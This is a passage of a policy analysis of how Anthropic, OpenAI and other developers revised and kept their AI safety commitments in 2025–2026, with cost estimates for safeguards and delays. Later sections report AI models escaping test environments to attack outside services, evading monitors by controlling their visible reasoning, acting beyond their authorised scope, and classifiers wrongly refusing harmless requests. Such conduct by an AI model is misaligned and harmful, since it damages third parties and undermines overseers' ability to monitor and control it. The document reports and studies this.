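Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept that commitment but loosened the rules for applying it. According to the changelog, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance and instead had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between current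 models and the threshold, and replaced a list of ASL-3 safeguards with general standards.

Anthropic made these changes partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. But outsiders could no longer ask whether a model had passed a named test, only whether the company's argument was convincing. Zhu found that in the same revision Anthropic also dropped its broader promise to pause scaling, without mentioning it.

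Version 2 included an exception for competition. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The promise to stop was therefore already conditional before 2026, though the condition was dangerous conduct by a rival.

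Anthropic made a smaller revision in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. It excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users gaining unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through a stolen model. That argument may well be right, but the timing would also fit a company narrowing a standard it could not meet.

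### What version 3 promises

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include the most demanding protections, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The remaining part of the pause clause is in an appendix about competitors. The table lists the promises in version 3.4, from July 2026. Its last row follows from what the appendix omits.

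| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
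| Some competitor with such a model has not contained the risk, or nobody can tell | No promise to delay |

Anthropic counts a model as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon would not trigger a delay under the appendix, even if Anthropic were far ahead of its rivals. For such a model, the company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses.

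The appendix also leaves "significant lead" undefined, and Anthropic decides whether it has one. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first situation may seldom arise. Version 3 also shifts the burden of proof. Anthropic may now continue unless the evidence about its rivals is clear, whereas version 2 required it to stop unless a rival's conduct excused it.

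In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause when its policy does not require it, and in version 3.4 it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. The delay to its next model's training seems to be a voluntary choice of this kind, since WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's aim as "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

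### Clauses at other developers

OpenAI's 2025 framework is worded more firmly. Its promise to halt development at the Critical level does not depend on OpenAI having a lead, and the company has since had to apply it to its GPT-6 Astra model. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This resembles the exception in Anthropic's version 2, because the company must stop unless a rival moves first. It also means the least careful company in the industry could give OpenAI an excuse to adjust its requirements.

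The other three developers weakened different parts of their clauses. Meta changed the consequence of a High-risk result, xAI removed its numerical condition for release, and Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from a trigger. The lack of a number will make it harder for outsiders to show that Google DeepMind has passed the threshold and owes a response.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument supports some exception for competition, but version 2 already had one. A broader exception is justified only if waiting until a rival is about to cross a threshold would be too late. That is plausible if a few months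 decide who leads, but the broader exception also means that Anthropic may now be the first to cross.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

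The rewritten policy is still ambiguous. Anthropic now defines the AI research threshold partly as a doubling in the pace of progress that automation plausibly helped cause. If models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power in a year, doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

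Anthropic's next risk report assesses risk as of a week later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that report with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a pace of 1.97 times the baseline from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

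Anthropic's remaining reason is the pressure, which Karnofsky described, to find that models fall short of a threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he takes significant responsibility for the change. He writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy but had allowed people to think it was "binding ourselves to the mast". He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design at the outset if he had thought about revisions then as he does now.

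Later events give this argument some support. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A company under strong pressure to deny crossing a threshold would probably not have declared it early. But the declaration came only five days after METR's review, and in an amended prospectus, where understating a risk can be legally dangerous. It also had few immediate consequences, because Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". If declaring a threshold has few consequences, a company has no motive to deny crossing it, but the threshold also loses much of its purpose.

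### What the critics say Anthropic withdrew

Critics reply that other people had acted on the old promises. A researcher who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause, or a legislator who accepted self-regulation for that reason, cannot take back that decision when the company changes its mind. Amodei offers some evidence of such reliance. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he writes that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice, though he does not say how many had the pause clause in mind.

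People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. An earlier description of if-then commitments said that developers would delay a model "if needed" until protections were ready. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter conceded that this did not explicitly mean a unilateral pause, but thought it odd to read the commitment as lapsing whenever others failed to delay. Another recalled that Anthropic staff had called the policy an explicit commitment. Karnofsky admitted that the company was responsible for the impression readers had formed, so it is difficult to blame them for relying on it.

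Some critics also think Anthropic drew the wrong lesson from its ambiguous thresholds. Models were approaching the levels its policy had warned about, and nobody could show that they were safe. Anthropic could have used that moment to press governments and other developers for an agreement, but it cited the lack of one as a reason to drop the clause. Defenders answer that it was hard to write better thresholds in 2023, and ask which critics proposed any at the time. That is a fair defence of the original drafting, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to resolve the ambiguity in favour of continuing.

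The argument continued into the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that Nathan Calvin, one of the company's critics, faulted it for, among other things, abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Claude Mythos and aggressively filtering biological content. His list is evidence about whether Anthropic will make sacrifices, but Calvin's complaint was that it no longer promises to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls an earlier slowdown pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". That criticism applies to the part of version 3 that depends on rivals' protections, but less to the promise to delay while in the lead, which doesn't require any rival to join.

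Some people who thought Anthropic had broken its word were still glad it was open about withdrawing the promise. Announcing a change months ahead gives employees, rivals and governments time to adjust, which they don't get when a company rewrites its policy just before a launch or quietly ignores it. But this openness doesn't show whether the company should have made the promise, or whether outsiders should believe its next one.

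### Breach, correction or neither

Rewriting a clause before it applies may be evidence about the company, even though it isn't a lapse. Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits, and argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". Reliable and unreliable companies are equally likely to make a pure correction, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the correction is no reason to trust the company less.

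If rewriting a clause amounts to breaking it, unreliable companies do it more often than reliable ones. Suppose 60% of unreliable companies and 20% of reliable ones would abandon a clause this way. The likelihood ratio is then 0.20 / 0.60, or one third, so an observer who was 50% confident that a company was reliable should drop to 25% after seeing the rewrite.

If an observer counts the rewrite as neither a kept promise nor a breach, the estimated chance that the company keeps its promise stays at 50%, but the chance of a pause falls because the promise now covers fewer cases. Suppose the old clause applied whenever a model crossed a threshold without adequate protections, so the chance of a pause was 50%. The new clause applies in a quarter of those cases, and in the rest the company pauses by choice 10% of the time. The chance of a pause is then (0.25 × 50%) + (0.75 × 10%) = 20%. If the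 observer instead treats the rewrite as a breach and lowers the 50% to 25%, the chance is about 14%.

With these invented figures, the narrower text accounts for most of the drop in the chance of a pause, and the dispute over whether Anthropic broke faith matters little. The result depends more on how often a company pauses when it isn't obliged to. If that figure is 40%, the chance of a pause is about 43% without the charge of breach and 36% with it.

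Anthropic's rewrite resembles both a correction and a breach. The company explained the change and added outside review, which has already produced a published disagreement with the company's own assessment. But competition between developers was known before 2026, the threshold for AI research was visibly near, and the change removed the most demanding obligation while adding lighter ones. Some loss of trust therefore seems right, but less than if the company had breached the old clause.

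Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal in its safety roadmap, a list of public goals separate from its policy, simply because it cannot reach that goal. The policy itself has no equivalent rule. The board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, but Anthropic need not publish the new text before the day it takes effect. It could therefore rewrite a clause in the week of a launch, which a requirement of, say, ninety days' notice would prevent.

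## What safety commitments cost to keep

The more a safety clause would cost to honour, the more tempted a company is to rewrite it for a launch. Developers rarely publish that cost, but their technical reports and Anthropic's prospectus contain enough information to estimate it.

### Reports, tests and outside attackers

Writing a safety report is the cheapest commitment to keep. If the tests are already complete and ten people on $500,000 a year spend two weeks on the report, it costs about $200,000, though that staffing is a guess.

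Testing costs more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a trial of ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. People with no training in biosafety answered questions about making biological agents, once with the product and once without it. Each person had at least a day to get used to the product first, and the results cover 167 one-hour quizzes. That is roughly 85 people spending about 10 hours each, and their time would cost $85,000 at $100 an hour. Thirty tests of that size would cost about $2.5 million.

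Developers also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. The most valuable find is a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for finding one, and calculates that the top bounty pays a skilled attacker about $520 an hour. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, estimated that outsiders spent 4,720 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's defences. At $520 an hour, that time would cost about $2.5 million, but the actual cost was probably much smaller because payment depended on success.

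Delaying a launch for safety testing can cost a developer more than the testing fees. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent's defences over four rounds of testing and repair. OpenAI began that work on an older model, so some of it was done before the last weeks leading up to launch.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls this a precaution. Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on tests related to weapons, and the company could not rule out that the model needed the protections. But Anthropic also said its policy requires them for any model it has not shown to be far enough below the threshold. The written commitment therefore probably left it less choice than "precaution"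 implies.

The main new protection is a set of classifiers, AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block anything that would help someone make a biological weapon. Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers for chemical weapons. With them, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them, but answering users took 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic described the overhead of the version it deployed only as "moderate".

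Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic considered the 23.7% overhead compatible with commercial use. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that it had limited the system's viability, though they were presenting a replacement with lower overhead. The new system first runs a simple check that reuses computation Claude has already done, and sends only the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. Anthropic puts the new overhead at about 1%, a reduction of about 95% in a year.

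Classifiers also block some harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant. The newer system flags 0.05% of traffic, including any requests it is right to block.

The Financial Express article *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. If refusals reduced sales in proportion, a refusal rate of 0.38% would have cost about $62 million and a rate of 0.05% about $8 million. The loss could be larger if frustrated customers left altogether, and biologists are the most likely to be frustrated. Anthropic exempts some organisations with a legitimate need from the classifiers, but vets each one by hand.

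The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including a second person's approval for any access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Of its employees, 5.2% worked on security, near the bottom of the 5–10% that its standard anticipated. For every 1,000 employees, that is 52 people, who would cost $26 million a year at $500,000 each, though the company would have employed many of them anyway.

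Anthropic also limited its costs through how it interpreted its own standard. It rejected stricter readings partly because they would "entail disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". It applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, and narrowed the security standard that same month. Each choice may be sensible, but these figures measure only the cost of the commitment as Anthropic interpreted it.

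### OpenAI's "High" safeguards

As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry when it launched the product in July 2025. A fast filter checks all traffic for biological content and passes anything it finds to a slower reasoning model, which judges whether the content is safe to show.

Anthropic reported a refusal rate for ordinary users, while OpenAI reported test results. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, but 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Few ordinary requests are this hard to classify, so the share of users it wrongly blocks must be far smaller. Expert testers still reported 25 needless refusals among their 179 submissions.

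Biologists bore most of this burden. OpenAI trained the product never to give detailed practical help on topics that could be useful for either vaccine research or weapons. It planned to give vetted scientists a less restricted version, but was still building that access program at launch.

The cost of security is harder to judge. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls its framework requires at the High level, and added that outsiders could not check such a claim even if OpenAI had made one.

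Google DeepMind's framework sets alert levels below its thresholds. Reaching one means that a threshold may be near and calls for a response plan, which is less demanding than a full safeguard tier. In August 2025, the company's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the alert level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported that its safeguards had delayed a launch. Both had prepared early. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model would have stronger protections, whether or not it proved to need them. OpenAI had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year. Companies seldom publish their internal launch dates, so outsiders would probably not notice a delay of a week or two.

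### How to price a delay

When a company holds back a new model, its existing models stay on sale, so it loses only the extra profit that the new one would have earned. It may also lose some customers for longer if rivals get ahead in the meantime. The cost is therefore:

Cost of a delay = T × m + V

T is the length of the delay in weeks, m is the extra profit per week from the new model, and V is the value of the lost lead.

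One example is Anthropic's decision to start training its next model at least six weeks late. Its current models remain available, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company's sales were $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $0.9 billion a week. The delayed model would go on sale in 2027, when sales may be higher.

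Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which left 45 cents of each dollar of revenue. The profit on an extra sale is probably higher, because that spending presumably includes training, which does not grow with each sale. Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating margin of 10%, but that understates the profit lost to a delay, because the company must pay salaries and rent whether or not it delays.

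| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly revenue | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.8 billion | Second-quarter sales (probably unaudited), with assumed growth of 0%, 50% and 100% |
| Extra revenue from the new model | 10% | 25% | 50% | Assumed |
| Profit on each extra dollar | 45 cents | 55 cents | 70 cents | Low figure from half-year accounts (probably unaudited), others assumed |
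| Profit lost in six weeks (T × m) | $0.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.8 billion | Calculated |
| Revenue lost to rivals afterwards | None | 2% for one year | 5% for two years | Assumed |
| Value of the lost lead (V) | $0 | $0.7 billion | $6.6 billion | Calculated |
| Total cost | $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $10.3 billion | Calculated |

Companies usually have the annual accounts in a prospectus audited, but not the accounts for the most recent months. The larger uncertainty is how much a new model adds to sales, which outsiders do not know. Changing that assumption from 10% to 50% multiplies the estimated lost profit by five.

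Some evidence points towards the lower end. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic announced two improved models on 9 November, so customers had something new to buy, and that smaller research projects are continuing. The company might also make up some of the six weeks later. thezvi notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. But six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If Anthropic is right that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI, a lost lead could be worth far more than the estimates in the table.

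The same method can be used to estimate the cost of other delays. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build more powerful ones, and Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for such work. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length and the middle estimate grew in proportion to the delay, the 14-day wait would cost about $0.6 billion per model and the 60-to-90-day wait $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion.

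A promise to pause becomes more expensive to keep as a company grows. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, the year it first promised to pause, so six weeks of sales came to less than $5 million. At its second-quarter 2026 rate, six weeks of sales is about $5.4 billion, over 1,000 times as much. Making the promise in 2023 was therefore little evidence that the company would keep it three years later.

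Even so, Anthropic could easily afford the middle estimate of $1.8 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the company's rise in value. The estimate is about 1.4% of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June.

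### The ladder

These estimates compare the cost of each kind of commitment for a company roughly the size of Anthropic in 2026. The estimate for safeguards is based on the assumption that half of the computing bill paid for answering customers. The estimate for withholding a model is based on the assumption that the company loses sales but keeps its lead, because staff can still use the model to build the next one.

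| Commitment | Estimated cost | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | $0.2 million | Assumed staffing and pay |
| Run a round of capability tests | $2.5 million | Participant numbers from OpenAI, assumed pay and number of tests |
| Pay outsiders to attack the safeguards | Up to $2.5 million | Hours from Sharma and colleagues, hourly rate from Anthropic |
| Run classifiers for a year | $90 million to $2.1 billion | Overheads of 1% and 23.7% and computing bill from Anthropic |
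| Withhold a finished model for six weeks | $0.2 billion to $3.8 billion | Anthropic's sales, assumed gain from the model |
| Delay a training run for six weeks | $0.2 billion to $10.3 billion | The same, plus an assumed loss of customers |

The first three commitments together cost about $5 million, and a six-week training delay costs about 350 times as much under the middle assumptions. A developer's perfect record on those three is therefore almost no evidence of whether it would accept the delay.

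A year of running classifiers at the original 23.7% overhead would cost more than a short delay. But a company can spread the cost of classifiers over every sale and reduce it through better engineering, while with a delay it loses profit within a few weeks and can let a rival move ahead.

### What a company gets back

A developer recovers some of these costs. Customers may prefer a supplier they trust, especially if their own regulators are watching. On the middle assumptions, a six-week delay would pay for itself if it raised Anthropic's revenue by about 5% for a year. The delay could also help the company keep researchers. For illustration, if it persuaded 50 of them to stay, and replacing each would cost $10 million in pay and lost work, the company would save $500 million.

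Praise from outside experts is another gain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, called OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent "industry-leading" in its *Risky Business*, though it asked how the company would vet scientists for wider access. Investors' reactions are harder to predict, since they may value a lower risk of disaster but dislike the expense. A delay is weaker evidence of a company's sincerity when these gains are larger.

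### Were the 2025 activations costly tests?

The activations cost far more than publishing a report, but they were still moderately cheap compared with withholding the model. Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2025 was about $3.4 billion. If serving customers took half of that and Opus 4 handled a third of the work, an overhead of 23.7% on that third would have cost about $135 million, or 4% of revenue. Withholding the model for the same six months would have cost about $470 million, under the middle assumptions about its extra revenue and profit.

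Activating ASL-3 safeguards was therefore the cheapest way to sell Opus 4 without breaking the policy, and a company that cared only about profit might well have done the same. The same was probably true of OpenAI, although it has published too little about its costs to check. Anthropic and OpenAI both had months to prepare, decided for themselves what counted as adequate protection, and launched with no reported delay.

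The activations show that both companies could build demanding safeguards before launch and would accept a continuing cost and some annoyed customers. This is useful evidence against the worry that a badly organised company would miss its threshold or reach it unprepared. It is much weaker evidence that either company would give up a launch to keep a commitment, because both could keep theirs and still launch.

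## What developers did when restraint was expensive

In 2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to give up a launch to keep its word. In 2026 both held back models or training runs that could have made them money, and Meta says it did too. How strongly this suggests that they would keep their written promises depends on why they held back. A company that pauses after an accident, or because its chief executive thinks it wise, shows that it is able to stop, but not that a written promise would make it stop.

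### Claude Mythos Preview

No clause required the longest delay of the year. In an October post on X, quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei said Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos for four months, starting in February. He estimated that the company had led its rivals by several months and thought it had probably lost much of that lead by waiting. Selected partners got access in April. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version in June, and that product executive Dianne Penn described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with it.

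Anthropic said it was worried about the model's hacking ability. Version 3 of its policy commits the company to a delay only when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so its restraint in this case was discretionary.

Withholding the model was probably also expensive. Anthropic sold between $10 billion and $15 billion of services over those months. Under the middle assumptions used earlier to estimate the cost of a delay, the company gave up $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, less whatever its partners paid. Sceptics who called the withholding a publicity stunt have to explain why a company already growing so fast would pay that much for publicity. Still, nobody outside Anthropic knows when the model was ready to sell, and the four-month figure is Amodei's own. The restriction also didn't keep everyone out, since Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group reached the model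 on the day of the announcement.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services (Fortune, 18 August 2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated (Fortune, 1 September 2026).

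OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

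OpenAI has given slightly different explanations for the two-week pause. Its August post attributed the wider slowdown both to the attack and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two weeks later, describes a pause after the attack to harden the company's training systems. The second account fits the order of events better, because OpenAI tightened its controls after the attack and before it reached its conclusion about Astra.

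This pause is weak evidence about the framework, because any company whose software had just broken into five other organisations would have legal and commercial reasons to find out how it happened before continuing.

### Astra and the promise to halt

The Astra decision is a closer test, because OpenAI had a written pause clause for this situation. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. According to Axios, OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" its framework. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a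 leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

The text and the conduct compare as follows.

| What the 2025 framework provides | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Models that have reached Critical, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, need extra safeguards during development | From 7 August it added isolated test environments, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of all Astra's work with tools |
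| OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard | It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls, while other Astra training and testing went on |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | It announced a rewrite on 18 August, then designated Astra Critical on 1 September using the existing definition |
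| Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release | It judged on 1 September that they did, and began the release on 3 September |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise turns on when the duty to halt began and what it means to have "specified" safeguards.

If the duty to pause began only with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI had nothing left to halt, because its new controls were already in place. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before that. A company that chooses when to declare a threshold crossed can avoid ever triggering the pause clause by putting its safeguards in place first.

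The duty may instead have begun on 7 August, which fits the framework's wording about forecasts better. OpenAI's post that day listed the controls it was introducing. If that list counts as specifying them, the duty ended the same day. If it doesn't count because it gave no measurable standard, OpenAI broke its promise by still training and testing some versions of Astra eleven days later.

OpenAI's conduct falls between these readings. It kept work paused until the controls were running rather than just written down, which is more than the loosest reading requires but less than most people would expect from a promise to halt development. The wording is so loose that an outsider cannot prove either a breach or compliance.

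OpenAI could easily have avoided the ambiguity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not specified its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI filled that gap only after almost sixteen months, when it had a nearly finished model to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds, so the company was drafting the standard and applying it in the same month.

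OpenAI's stricter treatment of Astra is the best evidence from 2026 that a written threshold affected what a developer did. For models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI required the new monitoring during reinforcement learning and during evaluations with tools. Once it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools, and it put the strictest security on work involving Astra or cyber models. The Hugging Face attack alone does not explain this difference, because Astra had played no part in it. OpenAI might, however, have been stricter with a more capable model even without the clause.

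The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. In a test based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Those monitors rely partly on reading the model's reasoning, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning revealed. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

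Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers, and that the broadly available version had stricter checks, which could block legitimate work by mistake. The release began 27 days after the 7 August announcement. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay, but the company never published the original release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 27 days was delay.

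### September and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again within weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

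The framework arguably required this pause, because a Critical model needs adequate safeguards throughout development, and a model escaping its restrictions is a sign that they are inadequate. But here too the pause followed an incident, so it is hard to say how much the framework influenced the decision. The pause also suggests that the August controls, which had satisfied OpenAI when it restarted its large run, did not stay adequate for long.

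At the end of that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, a quality OpenAI had singled out for praise in its predecessor. Of all OpenAI's decisions in 2026, this one looks most like an application of a withholding clause, since the framework forbids releasing such a model without sufficient safeguards. The published reports do not establish whether OpenAI's safety group invoked the clause or its executives simply did not want to sell a model that ignored instructions.

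Product launches continued in the meantime. According to the changelog for the Astra system card, OpenAI added safety information on two more GPT-6 models on 22 September and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, on 29 September. Pausing its next model doesn't prevent a developer from expanding the use of its current one.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to Scripps News, the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment work and to build computing systems that better protect its model weights. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei also disclosed that the company is holding back the general release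 of new advanced models. According to Tech Trenches, the hold covers some newer models until the classifiers that catch misuse improve.

No clause seems to have required the pretraining delay. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, before it told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research, the one that could trigger its remaining promise to delay. Amodei also describes the delay as a choice that no incident prompted.

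Tech Trenches sets out the sceptics' case. Only Anthropic saw the original November date, will see when training starts, and decides when the safety work is good enough. Nobody outside the company is known to be checking its 14-day wait before using a new model to help build its successors, and the wait exempts safety work. The prospectus had already listed a decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month" as a risk to investors, so the November essay presented an already disclosed delay as leadership. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches also notes that the company's warnings have often come close to a launch or a fundraising, though it concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned this.

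Anthropic replies that its choices have hurt it commercially. thezvi quotes Amodei's claim that the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", and answers that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't. On whether the delay happened, Anthropic has the better argument. In October it had listed the delay in its prospectus, where a false claim risked lawsuits and it could expect no praise for a true one. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that something really changed. The objection about products is fair but limited, because a delay in pretraining is supposed to slow the next generation of models and doesn't affect this quarter's sales.

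The short-term cost was therefore probably modest. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November* reports that existing investors did not expect a slower schedule to hurt near-term earnings, given the demand for current models. Any large loss would be in the company's lead over rivals, and nobody will be able to see it for months.

### What the share price can and cannot show

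Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45. The rise may not mean that investors regard restraint as free or even profitable.

*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock analysis, puts the gain in the company's market value at about $190 billion. The middle estimate for the cost of a six-week delay is $1.8 billion, or about 0.15% of the company's value that morning. Nobody could detect an effect that small in a stock whose price had already ranged from $73.85 to $108.99 in less than two weeks of trading. The delay had also been public since October, before the shares were on sale.

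That day, the index company MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, which obliges funds that track those indexes to buy them. Traders were speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations, and there were reports of a coming announcement on encryption. The shares opened up about 5% and, according to Tech Trenches, were up about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the gain came later in the day. That timing is consistent with purchases ahead of the index change, but it does not prove that they caused the rise.

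The price movement is evidence against the claim that a developer's share price will fall immediately if it announces a delay, but it doesn't help predict the effects of a six-month pause.

### Meta, Google and xAI

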